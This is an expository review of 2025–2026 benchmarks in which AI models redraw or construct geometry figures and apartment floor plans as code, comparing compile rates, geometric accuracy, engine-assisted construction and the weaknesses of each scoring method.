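Checking the geometric relations in a model's drawing avoids relying on a single reference drawing. *HistGramBench* (Tran, He and colleagues, November 2026) does this with 2,507 diagrams from mathematical works printed between 1551 and 1933. The model sees a scanned diagram and redraws it in TikZ. Two other models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Kimi K2.5, wrote the answer key, which contains only facts that both supported, such as "C lies on the circle" or "these lines are parallel", and averages 46 facts per diagram.

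A program reads the lines, circles and labels from the finished drawing, matches them to the objects in the key and tests each fact by measurement. The drawing can therefore be any size and in any position. When the program can't match an object, model judges decide instead, and they account for 33 to 41% of the verdicts.

The table shows the results for the six low-cost models given only the image. The recovery scores weight each group of related works equally, so the columns don't multiply exactly.

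| Model | Facts recovered | Answers with no drawing | Facts recovered when there was a drawing | Loss due to missing drawings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 59% | 27% | 81% | 69% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 52% | 30% | 72% | 58% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 39% | 30% | 66% | 65% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 31% | 40% | 58% | 67% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% | 49% | 73% | 85% |
| Nemotron Nano 12B v2 | 20% | 49% | 55% | 78% |

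Many of the missing drawings have trivial causes. Claude Haiku 4.5 left out the lines that open and close a LaTeX document in 1,009 of its 2,507 answers, and the scoring program didn't add them. If adding those lines made all 1,009 programs run, Haiku's share of usable answers would rise from 51% to 91%. If the new drawings were as accurate as its current ones, Haiku would recover about 65% of the facts, counting every diagram equally, compared with 57% for Gemma 4 26B. This is a rough estimate because the broken programs may belong to harder diagrams and some of Gemma's failures may be just as easy to repair.

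Other models failed for different reasons. Nemotron reached the answer-length limit 651 times, and Llama 4 Maverick used forbidden commands in 292 answers.

The recovery scores for finished drawings are slightly inflated. If a drawing lacks a circle, the model loses credit for the circle itself, but the scoring excludes facts about what touches the circle or lies on it. Counting those facts as errors lowers the models' overall scores by 2 to 5 percentage points. Nobody checked the answer keys by hand, although when an earlier pair of writers produced keys for artificial diagrams with known geometry, 170 of the 172 checkable facts were true.

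### Relations that a small error destroys

Tran and colleagues follow the philosopher Kenneth Manders in dividing the relations into co-exact and exact. Co-exact relations, such as a point lying inside a region or between two others, or two lines crossing, still hold after a small drawing error. Exact relations, such as parallel lines, right angles and tangents, hold only if the positions satisfy an equation.

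Take a circle with centre (0, 0) and a radius of 3. The point (1, 1) is inside it and stays inside if the model misplaces it by 0.2. The horizontal line y = 3 touches the circle at the top. If the model draws it at y = 2.8 instead, the line cuts through the circle, and the part inside has a length of

$$2\sqrt{3^2 - 2.8^2} \approx 2.15.$$

The same small error leaves the first relation intact but clearly breaks the second. A model that estimates coordinates by eye can therefore get most co-exact relations right, but it needs a calculation or some luck to get the exact ones right. It can also write code that enforces the exact relations, as the next section describes.

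All six models recovered a smaller share of the exact relations (17 to 44%) than of the co-exact ones (24 to 55%), with gaps of 6 to 14 points. Missing drawings score zero, so the gap is probably wider among the drawings the models produced. The key is also weighted toward relations that are easy to see, since it includes only 40% of the tangents that either writer proposed.

Part of the gap comes from how strict the tests are, however. A point counts as lying on a circle if it is within 1% of the length of the drawing's diagonal, $D$. For a tangent, the distance $d$ from the circle's centre to the line must satisfy two conditions, where $r$ is the radius:

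$$|d - r| \le 0.015\,r \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sqrt{\max(0,\; r^2 - d^2)} \le 0.01\,D.$$

The second expression is half the length of the chord that the line cuts through the circle. If the radius is 100 and the diagonal is 400, a point can be 4 units off the circle and still count as lying on it. A line that misses the circle by 1.5 units counts as a tangent, but a line that cuts into it by 0.1 units fails, because half the chord is 4.5 units long and the limit is 4. Rounding coordinates to two decimal places can cause a small drawing to fail this test.

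Tangents make up only about one in seven of the exact relations, so this can't explain the whole gap. Parallels are the largest group, and their test is looser, allowing directions to differ by up to 1.5 degrees.

Depending on the model, 21 to 36% of the drawings that included at least 80% of the required objects still had something in the wrong place, contradicting at least one relation in the key. Every model's most common label error was writing the right letter beside the wrong object.

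### Stronger models copying school figures

Stronger models have much less trouble writing code that runs. *TriGeoBench* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) tested nine models on figures from Chinese secondary-school exams. The models had to redraw each figure in TikZ, and people accepted a drawing only if it preserved the important objects, labels and relations. The models also solved the exam problems from the text and the figure. The table shows drawing and problem-solving results, in per cent, for the four commercial models and the open model that drew best.

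| Model | Programs that ran | Drawings accepted | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.1 | 73.7 | 43.0 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 88.2 | 50.2 | 74.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.6 | 43.9 | 66.8 |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 93.0 | 42.9 | 84.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 93.5 | 12.8 | 32.8 |

GPT-5.4's programs almost always ran, but more than half of its drawings were wrong. Qwen2.5-VL-72B had a similar compile rate but got only about one drawing in eight right. When Wang, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned six small models, all six drew more figures correctly, even though the compile rate fell for three of them. Gemma 3 12B's compile rate fell from 87.0% to 72.7%, while its share of accepted drawings rose from 0.6% to 11.3%.

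These results also offer a better test of whether solving and drawing are separate skills, since the same models did both on problems from the same exams. Among the commercial models, the best at drawing was the worst at solving, and vice versa, which supports Peng and colleagues. But Gemini 3.1 Pro's solving score is suspiciously low, and the researchers mention answer formatting as a possible cause. The five open models were poor at both tasks, so the two skills do seem to improve together over a wider range of models. Copying a visible figure is also easier than constructing one from words, because the figure shows where everything goes.

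GPT-5.4's results on other tests vary a lot. In the study by Kashyap and colleagues, 90% of its programs ran, but its pictures matched the references less closely than those of the other 10 models, even on the 1,068 figures that every model drew. The researchers looked at some of its drawings and found long coordinate calculations with mistakes that didn't stop the program from running. In *Vision2Code*, however, GPT-5.4 had the highest average score of the nine models and scored 4.1 to 4.6 out of 5 on the three geometry sets.

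The low scores may partly reflect the measures Kashyap and colleagues used. One is the overlap between the edges in the two pictures, which, like pixel comparison, gives a low score to a correct figure drawn in a slightly different place. Even the best model's overlap was only 0.10 out of 1. GPT-5.4 may also be better at drawing in Python than in TikZ.

### Broken code or wrong figures

The next table divides the lost points between answers with no picture and pictures that were wrong or incomplete. For the competition problems, a failed program scores zero and a finished picture gets the judge's score, averaged over all ten runs. For the school figures, the table assumes that failed programs counted as rejected drawings.

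| Task | Models | Lost to missing pictures | Lost to wrong or incomplete pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition problems, in Asymptote | five, two of them small | 77% | 23% |
| Historical diagrams, in TikZ | six low-cost | 58–85% | 15–42% |
| School figures, in TikZ | four commercial | 8–24% | 76–92% |
| School figures, in TikZ | five open | 7–33% | 67–93% |

Broken code accounts for most of the measured failure on the competition problems and historical diagrams, but only a small part of it on the school figures. Differences in scoring exaggerate this contrast. One misplaced label makes a whole school figure count as wrong, but in a historical diagram it makes only one of about 46 facts wrong. The compile rates are easier to compare, and they still differ: 36% on average for the competition problems, 51 to 73% for the historical diagrams, and 88 to 96% for the commercial models on school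 figures.

The last column is only an upper limit on misplaced geometry, because it also includes missing objects and wrong labels. None of the studies fully separates these errors. When Kashyap and colleagues inspected 200 drawings by hand, label errors were the most common problem, followed by wrong coordinates and scales.

None of these studies had GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 draw anything. If the code these models write runs at least as often as code from Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, nearly all of their remaining errors on figures like these will be mistakes in the drawings rather than code that fails to run.

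## Letting a geometry engine compute the positions

Take a circle of radius 3 around the origin O, and a point P at (5, 0). The upper tangent from P touches the circle at T = (1.8, 2.4). Suppose a model works out the coordinates itself and writes (2, 2.4). Then

$$OT = \sqrt{2^2 + 2.4^2} \approx 3.12,$$

so T lies 0.12 outside the circle, and the angle OTP is about 91 degrees instead of 90. At a glance the figure looks right, but it fails both checks: T isn't on the circle, and the line isn't perpendicular to the radius. HistGramBench's tests for points on circles and for tangents allow small errors, and they would still reject this figure.

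A geometry engine instructed to draw the tangent can't make this error. It can find T by drawing a second circle with OP as its diameter, because any point T on that circle (other than O and P) makes OTP a right angle. The engine computes where the two circles meet, which gives x = 1.8 and y = ±2.4. Both solutions give valid tangents, so the model can still pick the wrong one.

### Constructing relations instead of declaring them

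In *GeoBuildBench*, Kim, Yang and Zhang (2026) tested how often models get such programs right. They collected 489 plane-geometry problems from Chinese school material and designed a small construction language for drawing them. The language has commands for intersections, midpoints, perpendiculars, rotations and so on, but none for declaring that two lines are parallel or that an angle is 40 degrees, so the model has to find steps that produce the relation.

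In one problem, PA and PB are tangents to a circle with centre O, and the angle APB is 40 degrees. The quadrilateral OAPB has right angles at A and B, so the angle AOB must be 180 − 40 = 140 degrees. A correct program can place A on the circle and B 140 degrees further round, draw the perpendiculars to the radii at A and B, and intersect them to get P. The engine computes the positions, but the model has to work out the 140-degree angle, which isn't given in the problem.

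A program then checks the figure against a list of required objects and relations, so any correct figure passes, whatever its size or position. The model gets five attempts, and after each one it receives a picture of the result and a list of code errors, missing objects and unsatisfied relations. The last three columns of the table are totals for the whole benchmark.

| Model | Figures correct | Average attempts when correct | Code errors | Missing objects | Unsatisfied relations |
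|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 78.9% | 1.87 | 194 | 939 | 1,119 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 75.3% | 1.55 | 161 | 329 | 932 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 42.2% | 2.30 | 928 | 2,042 | 1,817 |
| Llama-3.2-90B-Vision | 21.3% | 2.23 | 819 | 1,823 | 1,584 |

These models date from 2024 and 2025. The totals don't show how many problems ended with a program that didn't run, so we can't fully separate broken code from wrong figures. One code error may also leave later objects missing and so be counted in several columns.

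The feedback makes the task easier than ordinary drawing, because the program reports back the same relations it uses for scoring. GPT-4.1 extracted these relations from the problem texts, and people checked them. Someone who asks for a diagram usually has no such list, so the model would have to write its own checks and might misread the request the same way in both the checks and the diagram.

All four models got angles wrong more often than any other relation. An engine would get these angles right if the model used a rotation, but the language also lets the model type coordinates. If the model gives point T the coordinates (2, 2.4), the engine will put it there.

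Kim and colleagues also had to remove problems that no figure can satisfy. In one of them, BD is a median of the triangle ABC, AB is 5, BC is 3 and the perimeter of ABD is 11. The question asks for the perimeter of BCD. Since AD and DC are equal, AD + BD = 6 gives the answer, 3 + 6 = 9. But a theorem about medians requires

$$AD^2 + BD^2 = \frac{5^2 + 3^2}{2} = 17,$$

and two numbers that add up to 6 have squares that add up to at least 18. No such triangle exists, although a model could answer the question correctly without ever noticing. This is an extreme case of the gap between solving a problem and drawing it.

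### Objects that don't exist

For every model, the most common code error was a reference to an object that the program had never created. These references made up 87 of GPT-5.1's 194 code errors and 554 of Qwen's 928. For example, a program might create points A and B and then try to construct a perpendicular to line AB without first creating that line.

Kim and colleagues take these errors as a sign that models fail to track the figure as it grows. That may be right, but some could be naming mistakes in an unfamiliar language, made even when the model has correctly worked out where the line should go. The errors are easy to detect because the engine reports the missing object. GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash took an average of 1.3 and 1.2 further steps to recover from a code error, compared with 1.7 for Qwen and 1.8 for Llama.

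When Kim and colleagues translated the problems from Chinese into English, Qwen's success rate rose from 42.2% to 57.9%, while GPT-5.1's rose only from 78.9% to 80.8%. They don't explain Qwen's improvement, which is surprising for a model from a Chinese company. It does show that many of Qwen's failures on the Chinese version can't have come from an inability to construct the figures.

### Switching off the pictures

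Kim and colleagues ran the two open models again with text feedback only, to find out whether models use the picture of their own drawing.

| Model | Pictures | Figures correct | Code errors | Missing objects | Unsatisfied relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | on | 42.2% | 928 | 2,042 | 1,817 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | off | 39.1% | 85 | 131 | 100 |
| Llama-3.2-90B-Vision | on | 21.3% | 819 | 1,823 | 1,584 |
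| Llama-3.2-90B-Vision | off | 23.1% | 1,108 | 2,408 | 2,165 |

The pictures barely affected success. The number of problems solved changed by about 15 for Qwen and 9 for Llama, in opposite directions. This fits the finding in *Render-in-the-Loop* that models gain little from seeing their unfinished drawings unless they have trained on them. Here the text feedback already lists what is wrong, so the pictures add little information.

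Qwen's error counts are much harder to understand. All three fell more than tenfold without pictures, yet Qwen solved slightly fewer problems. Kim and colleagues suggest that pictures give Qwen more workable ideas but also confuse it about which objects exist. That doesn't fully explain the counts. Without pictures, Qwen failed on about 298 problems, and each failure involves at least one error. The three counts total only 316, or about one error per failed problem, compared with about 17 with pictures. A model that fails after up to five attempts would normally make more than one error. Perhaps the counts without pictures cover only some of the problems, or many runs ended without a program to check, but this is a guess.

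### Drawing and measuring in turns

In GeoBuildBench, the model can submit a whole program and then receive feedback on what went wrong. *Draw2Think* (May 2026) lets it work in smaller steps. The model proposes a few actions, such as adding a point or a perpendicular, and GeoGebra carries them out. The model then receives the new objects, any error messages and any measurements it requested, and chooses its next actions. It has 55 commands for building and editing a plane figure and 24 for measuring or checking it. The main tests used Gemini 3 Flash, released in December 2025, without further training.

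Measurements can reveal a misplaced point without the model having to judge angles by eye. In one circle problem, the model put a point D at 120 degrees and then measured an angle that the problem gave as 120 degrees. GeoGebra returned 30 degrees, so the model reflected D across the vertical axis, and a second measurement confirmed the new position.

*Draw2Think* distinguishes between computing a figure exactly and constructing the figure the problem describes. GeoGebra guarantees only the first. Its measurements are exact for the figure on the canvas, and a line created as a perpendicular is perpendicular, but if the model constructs the wrong triangle, the measurements will be of that triangle and not the one in the problem.

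The researchers used GeoGoal, a set of 256 problems with 13,254 relations, to test whether the finished figures satisfied the relations in each problem. Another program read the figures' coordinates and checked each relation without seeing the model's reasoning. The figures satisfied 95.9% of the relations, and 84.0% of the figures satisfied every relation in their problem.

The errors are heavily concentrated, with all the failures in 41 problems and an average of 13 in each. A problem has about 52 relations, so if each one failed independently about 4% of the time, only about 12% of the figures would be completely correct. One wrong step seems to make everything that depends on it wrong. In one problem, the engine rejected three early commands but accepted all the later ones. The finished figure still satisfied only 43% of the required relations, because the model's plan had left some of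 them out.

These impressive scores don't show how much the engine contributed, because *Draw2Think* doesn't report how Gemini 3 Flash does on GeoGoal when it writes the coordinates itself. The paper instead compares them with the older Gemini 2.5 Pro's results from another study, where a model graded the answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 88.7% of the relations and 44.5% of the whole problems right. GeoGoal is also easier than most requests for a diagram, because its texts read almost like a list of construction steps: choose a point A, construct B at a distance of 14, and so on.

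### What the model can still get wrong

Even with an engine, the model types some coordinates itself, and it tends to round them. Suppose it draws an equilateral triangle with sides of 4 by typing the corners as (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 3.46). The exact height is $2\sqrt3 \approx 3.4641$, so two of the sides come out at about 3.9965. The triangle would pass a relation check with a tolerance of 0.1%, but the lengths GeoGebra measures for those two sides will be slightly off. In GeoGoal, among the figures that passed every check, 99 of the 6,216 requested values were off because of imprecise coordinates, and all 99 were lengths. The model can avoid this error by asking the engine for an equilateral triangle instead of typing its corners.

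About 95% of the commands succeeded. Of those that failed, about 35% referred to objects that didn't exist, which was the most common error in GeoBuildBench. Another 37% failed because an earlier command had produced an undefined object without any warning. When one failed command caused others to fail, the model still recovered and answered correctly in 70% of the problems.

The model still has to make choices when it constructs a tangent. GeoGebra's tangent command may return one line or two, and the instructions in *Draw2Think* warn the model about this. To get a single, reliable point of contact, they recommend the second circle from the start of this section, whose diameter is OP. The model then selects one of the two intersections by number and must check that it is the right one.

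### Better answers on some problems, worse on others

Most tests in *Draw2Think* measure whether the model answers geometry questions correctly, which is a different skill from drawing. The table gives the percentage of questions Gemini 3 Flash answered correctly alone and with GeoGebra. The last two columns count the questions it got right only with GeoGebra and only without it.

| Benchmark | Problems | Alone | With GeoGebra | Right only with | Right only without |
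|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geo3K | 601 | 98.2 | 95.3 | 6 | 23 |
| PGPS9K | 1,000 | 94.5 | 90.5 | 13 | 53 |
| GeoQA/UniGeo | 754 | 93.6 | 96.9 | 40 | 15 |
| MathVerse, plane | 510 | 87.5 | 91.0 | 29 | 11 |
| GeoSketch | 390 | 81.8 | 85.9 | 26 | 10 |
| MathVerse, solid | 119 | 82.4 | 88.2 | 10 | 3 |
| SolidGeo, hardest level | 177 | 59.9 | 76.3 | 36 | 7 |

The abstract reports gains of up to 4.1 points in plane geometry and 16.4 in solid geometry. But accuracy fell by 2.9 points on Geo3K and 4.0 on PGPS9K, where the model was already strong. Across the 3,796 problems in all eight plane benchmarks, using GeoGebra turned 133 wrong answers into right ones and 128 right answers into wrong ones, for a net gain of five.

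A plausible explanation for the losses is that a model that can answer in two lines of algebra gains nothing from building the figure first, and each extra command is another chance to make a mistake. The researchers suggest that models should learn when to use the engine.

The gain in solid geometry is much larger, though some of it may come from extra time. The model alone had a single call of at most 120 seconds, while with GeoGebra it had up to 30 turns of at most 120 seconds each. On the SolidGeo problems, 33 attempts with GeoGebra each took more than 120 seconds in total, compared with a net gain of 29 problems. Extra time can't explain the whole gain, because the typical attempt was faster with GeoGebra (63 seconds, compared with 73). On the plane benchmarks too, the model alone had given no response to many of the problems it solved with GeoGebra, so the gains come partly from filling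 in missing answers rather than correcting wrong ones.

Measurement seems to improve accuracy. On a subset of 379 problems, accuracy was 96.3% with all the commands and 91.3% without those for measuring and checking. The true effect may be larger than this difference, because the model still made some measurements without those commands by adding angle and distance objects to the figure and reading their values.

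With the engine, GPT-5.4 answered 106 of 112 olympiad problems correctly, up from 100, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 103, also up from 100. Gemini 3 Flash stayed at 100. The cost for GPT-5.4 rose from $4.60 to as much as $40.50.

### Drawing on request

GenExam's mathematics section tests drawing with 151 requests for diagrams. A model judge checks whether each picture contains everything required, with correct spelling, readable labels and sound logic. Gemini 3 Flash with GeoGebra met this strict standard on 68.2% of the requests. The best image generators as of April 2026 were Nano Banana 2 (56.3%), Nano Banana Pro (55.6%) and GPT-Image-2 (50.3%).

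The lead is real, but it is smaller than one might expect from exact geometry because of failures that an engine doesn't prevent. Five were timeouts, and most of the others were diagrams with overlapping labels or a missing element, such as a label or a dashed helper line. Solid figures were the weakest type, with 2 of 11 meeting the strict standard. The comparison is with image generators, so it doesn't show how well the same model would do by writing ordinary drawing code.

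### Searching for coordinates that satisfy a list

With a construction language, the model has to find an order of steps. A constraint solver removes this burden. The model only lists what must be true, and the solver looks for coordinates that satisfy the list. For the tangent, the unknowns are the coordinates $(x, y)$ of T, and the two constraints are that T lies on the circle and that OTP is a right angle:

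$$x^2 + y^2 = 9, \qquad x(x-5) + y^2 = 0.$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 5x = 9. In the problem with two tangents, the model could state that the angle APB is 40 degrees, without working out the 140 degrees.

*MagicGeo* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind. A language model translates the text into points and constraints, and a solver tries values for the unknown coordinates until all the constraints hold. If the solver finds no solution, the language model receives the error and tries again. Once the solver succeeds, the language model writes TikZ code using the solved coordinates. The retries can catch faulty syntax or contradictory constraints, but not a missing constraint, because leaving one out makes the rest easier to satisfy.

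Wang and colleagues ran *MagicGeo* on 220 exam problems and scored the figures with CLIP, which measures how well an image matches a text or another image in general content. On similarity to the reference figures, *MagicGeo* scored 89.9 and the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 scored 82.2. On similarity to the text, Stable Diffusion scored higher, at 34.0 to 32.7. These scores don't show whether the figures were geometrically correct, because CLIP can't check details such as whether an angle is 90 degrees.

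Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoLoom*, measure the constraints directly. Their system divides the points into two groups. Some, such as midpoints, intersections and points of tangency, follow from other points by a formula. The rest are free, and the solver moves them at random and keeps the moves that bring the figure closer to the constraints. For each constraint it computes a value $C_k$, usually the actual size divided by the required size. The deviation of the whole figure is that of its worst constraint:

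$$L = \max_k\, |1 - C_k|.$$

If an angle should be 90 degrees but measures 91, then $C_k = 91/90$ and the deviation is about 1.1%. Using the maximum deviation reveals a badly broken constraint even when many others are satisfied.

The solver stops when the deviation falls below 5%, which is a loose tolerance for geometry. It would accept a "right angle" anywhere between 85.5 and 94.5 degrees, including the 91 degrees of the misplaced tangent. The effect depends on how the language model phrases the request. In one of the examples, a triangle has a line AD perpendicular to BC at D. In one version of the formal text, D is constructed by dropping a perpendicular from A, and the system computes it exactly. In another, D is described as a point on BC such that AD and BC are perpendicular, and the solver only has to get within 5%. Wei and colleagues treat the two versions as equivalent, but only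 the first guarantees an exact right angle.

People checked the figures the system produced for 430 school problems. The best version, which used a Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on 4,300 translated problems, got 85.3% right. DeepSeek-V3 got 81.2% with instructions alone. Both models are text-only, which is enough because the input is text. So a small fine-tuned model can do this translation about as well as a much larger one.

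More than half of the best version's failures came from the search. On about 8% of the problems, the solver got stuck on a nearly correct figure that no small move could improve. Another 3% failed because the model wrote the letters of a line in the wrong order, and 3% because two points almost coincided. Constraint solving makes the language model's job easier but adds a new source of errors. A construction engine doesn't search, so it doesn't get stuck in this way.

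Wei and colleagues also report average deviations of 0.75 for lengths and 1.82 for angles with the fine-tuned 7B model, presumably in per cent. These averages are less informative than the manual check because, under the formula used, an angle that is 4 degrees too large cancels out one that is 4 degrees too small. Wei and colleagues also show examples of DeepSeek-V3 getting the geometry wrong when it wrote ordinary drawing code (SVG) directly, but they don't measure how often this happens.

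### Rewarding figures that pass exact checks

An engine can also grade figures during training. Zhang and colleagues did this for Faire, the GeoGebra-writing model that did well on GGBench's intermediate steps. Faire alternates between reasoning and drawing, and its reward has four parts:

$$R = C_{\text{answer}} + \beta\,(C_{\text{geometry}} + C_{\text{picture}} + C_{\text{text}}).$$

Each $C$ is 1 or 0, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the drawing. $C_{\text{geometry}}$ is 1 only if the program runs and passes every check in GeoGebra, such as whether a line is tangent to a circle. Models set the other two by checking whether the picture is readable and whether the construction matches the written reasoning. Unlike a reward for visual resemblance, the geometric check gives no credit for a line that is almost tangent.

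Before this stage, the model had learned from about 4,600 worked solutions. The table gives its accuracy on 1,025 school problems, with and without drawing.

| Training | Text only | With drawing |
|---|---|---|
| Worked solutions | 68.1% | 62.5% |
| Worked solutions, then rewards | 71.2% | 74.8% |

After training only on worked solutions, the model did worse when it drew than when it didn't. Zhang and colleagues argue that it had learned to imitate the format of switching between text and code, but not to make drawings it could rely on. After the model was trained with rewards, drawing improved its score by 3.6 points.

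It's less clear that the exact checks caused the improvement. Accuracy fell from 74.8% to 65.9% without them, but it fell almost as far without the picture judge (66.5%) or the check against the reasoning (66.2%). Rewarding only programs that ran gave 64.3%. Any two of the three signals therefore added about 2 points, while all three together added about 10. That is strange for signals that partly overlap, and repeated training runs would show whether the pattern holds.

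Faire's figures passed 60.4% of the geometric checks, up from 25.5% for the model it started from. GPT-5.2 scored 36.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 22.5%. Programs that didn't run probably scored zero, so broken code may account for some of this gap. Faire also had the advantage of training on the same kind of check.

Another weakness is that a model writes the checks. According to the main text, the checks come from the problem, but the prompt printed in the appendix supplies only the finished picture and its code. If the model was given only those, its checks would still catch the misplaced tangent, because the picture seems to show a tangent and GeoGebra would find that the line misses the circle. But if the problem asked for a square inside a circle and the picture showed a circle inside a square, the checks would be based on the wrong figure and it would pass. Only the other two judges could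 catch that error.

Zhang and colleagues also tested Faire on GenExam's mathematics section, where it scored 9.3 and 52.3. *Draw2Think* lists these numbers as the benchmark's strict and relaxed scores. Zhang and colleagues instead describe them as "structural" and "relational" correctness and conclude that training with rewards taught the model to value structure, which strict and relaxed scores don't show. By the strict standard, Faire drew 9.3% of the figures correctly, compared with 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash with GeoGebra. Gemini is a much stronger model, and it could also measure and repair its figure before finishing, while Faire's checks came only after it had written its code.

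## Floor plans from apartment photographs

A geometry engine can compute exact positions only after the model has supplied the right relations. Finding those relations is the hard part of drawing an apartment's floor plan from photographs, because no photograph shows the whole apartment. The model has to recognise the same doorway from both sides, determine which rooms it joins and estimate each room's size.

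*Blueprint-Bench* (Petersson, Backlund and colleagues at Andon Labs, 2025) tested AI systems on drawing floor plans of 50 apartments from about 20 photographs of each. Vision-language models wrote the plans as SVG code, and image generators drew them directly. Two agents, Codex CLI with GPT-5 and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4, could also reopen the photographs, run programs and revise their drawings.

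For a baseline, models drew typical floor plans without seeing any photographs. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 did significantly better than this baseline, but most of the other models and agents didn't.

Some of the low scores came mainly from broken drawing rules rather than misplaced rooms. The rules required black walls, green doors and one red dot in each room. The scoring program finds each room by spreading outwards from its dot until it meets a wall or a door, so it misses rooms without dots and spreads into the next room through any gap in a wall. GPT-4o left out dots, and the image generator Nano Banana kept adding furniture and windows, so the program often couldn't read their plans. GPT Image mostly followed the rules but still scored only about as well as the baseline.

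The chance to revise didn't help much either. Codex looked at all the photographs, wrote a program to draw the plan and submitted the result without looking at it. Claude Code inspected its drawings and often improved them, but its first drafts were much worse than Codex's and its final plans weren't significantly better than the baseline. In one case it wrongly declared that every room was fully enclosed.

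### From the baseline to the human score

The second version, Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, came out in May 2026 and tests only agents. Each agent works through the 50 apartments one after another and keeps a notepad, so it can apply what it learned from one apartment to the next. Andon Labs also rescales the scores. If a model's plans average $s$ on the original scale and the baseline averages $b$, the published score is

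$$\frac{s-b}{1-b}.$$

Models that match the baseline or do worse therefore score 0, and a perfect model scores 1. The table shows some of the results.

| | Score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 0.586 |
| Human (12 apartments) | 0.586 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.544 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.512 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.497 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.419 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.362 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.330 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.304 |
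| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.265 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.245 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.067 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 |

GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 were the top three when the benchmark came out. The best score has since risen from 0.362 to 0.586, and Andon Labs estimates that the frontier improves by about 0.04 a month. Cheaper models have improved too. Claude Haiku 4.5 did no better than the baseline, but Haiku 5.5 scores higher than Opus 5, a model from a larger, more expensive line. However, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.145, less than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. All these scores predate GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

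Gemini 3 Flash scored zero even though it did well with GeoGebra in *Draw2Think*, where the text of the problem stated the relations.

Andon Labs reports that all the models scored about 90% on the number of rooms, and that the stronger ones did better mainly by getting the connections between rooms right. This suggests that badly formatted plans weren't the main problem in the second version, because missing dots and gaps in walls would have made the room counts wrong. It also means that better room counting can explain very little of the progress since May.

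### What the score measures

The score has six parts.

| Part | Weight | What the program compares |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 50% | which pairs of rooms share a door |
| Doors per room | 20% | how many doors each room has |
| Density | 10% | the number of connections, as a share of all possible pairs of rooms |
| Rooms | 10% | the total number of rooms |
| Doors | 5% | the total number of doors |
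| Door directions | 5% | how many doors are in horizontal and in vertical walls |

The first part is like the overlap score for shapes, but it compares lists of connections. The program divides the number of connections that appear in both plans by the number that appear in at least one. Density depends almost entirely on the number of rooms and doors, so a model can earn about a quarter of the score by getting these two totals right, even if it puts the rooms in the wrong places.

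According to *Blueprint-Bench 2*, a summary by the research group Epoch AI, the scoring is deterministic and uses no model judge. This avoids the disagreements between judges that affect many drawing benchmarks. But the scoring program doesn't measure how well the drawn rooms overlap the real ones, so it ignores lengths and proportions.

Take an apartment with three rooms in a row. One door joins the living room to the bedroom, and another joins the bedroom to the bathroom. Suppose a model draws the same row with these dimensions:

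| Room | Real size | Drawn size |
|---|---|---|
| Living room | 6 × 5 m (30 m²) | 2.0 × 12 m (24 m²) |
| Bedroom | 4 × 5 m (20 m²) | 1.9 × 12 m (22.8 m²) |
| Bathroom | 2 × 5 m (10 m²) | 1.8 × 12 m (21.6 m²) |

The drawn apartment is three narrow strips, and its bathroom is more than twice as large as the real one. The plan still gets a perfect score because it has the right number of rooms and doors, the right connections between rooms, and the right order of room sizes.

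The program also accepts plans that the model has rotated or mirrored. Rotation is harmless, because interior photographs rarely show which way is north. But mirroring is an error, because the photographs show whether the bathroom door is on the left or the right of the hall, and someone following a mirrored plan would turn the wrong way. A benchmark that accepts mirrored plans can't show whether models still confuse left and right.

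### When a small error costs a lot

The score can also be far too strict, at least in the first version. The program doesn't identify which room is the kitchen, so it numbers the rooms by size and compares the connections between the numbered rooms. If two rooms swap places in the size order, all their connections can count as wrong.

Suppose a hall opens onto a living room, a bedroom, a kitchen and a bathroom. The kitchen measures 8.1 square metres and is the third-largest room, and the hall measures 7.9 and is the fourth. They share a wall 3 metres long. If the model draws this wall just 5 centimetres too far into the kitchen, the kitchen shrinks to 7.95 square metres and the hall grows to 8.05, so they swap numbers. The connections are then:

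- in the real apartment, 4–1, 4–2, 4–3 and 4–5
- in the drawing, 3–1, 3–2, 3–4 and 3–5

Only the door between rooms 3 and 4 appears in both lists, which together contain seven different connections. The connection score falls from 1 to 1/7, and the total falls by at least

$$0.5 \times \left(1 - \frac17\right) \approx 0.43.$$

So a wall that is 5 centimetres out of place can cost nearly half the marks, while the three narrow strips cost nothing.

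Petersson and colleagues knew about this weakness and tried to avoid it by having language models read the plans, so that the program could match rooms by name. But the models kept treating neighbouring rooms as connected when there was no door between them. They also often named the living room as the largest room when it wasn't, presumably because it usually is. The researchers also tried comparing wall positions, but found that this penalised small mistakes heavily and unpredictably.

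### The comparison with people

The human score is a weak standard for much the same reason. In the first study, people drew all the connections correctly and lost marks for putting some rooms in the wrong size order. That study also used 12 apartments for the human comparison, so the 0.586 in the second version probably comes from the same drawings.

If so, the second version must still number the rooms by size. Otherwise plans with all the right connections would have scored close to 1. Gemini 4 Carbon may therefore have reached 0.586 with quite different mistakes, for example by putting doors between the wrong rooms but ranking the rooms by size more accurately. The equal scores don't show that it understands an apartment's layout as well as a person does. Petersson and colleagues suspected in 2025 that a different scoring method would give people a much larger lead.

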